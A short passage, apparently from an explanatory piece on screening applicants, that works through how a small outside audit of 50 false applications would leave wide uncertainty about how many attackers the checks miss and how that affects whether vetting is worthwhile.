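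An outside audit could replace the guesses in the worked example with measurements, but a small one would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose an auditor sends in 50 false applications and five succeed. The best estimate is that the checks miss 10% of attackers, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 3% and 22%. With 100 attackers among 10,000 applicants, the highest harm at which vetting was still worthwhile could then be between about 400*b* and 2,700*b*. The auditor would need several hundred applications to narrow that range much, and would have to vary them because real attackers will lie in different ways.
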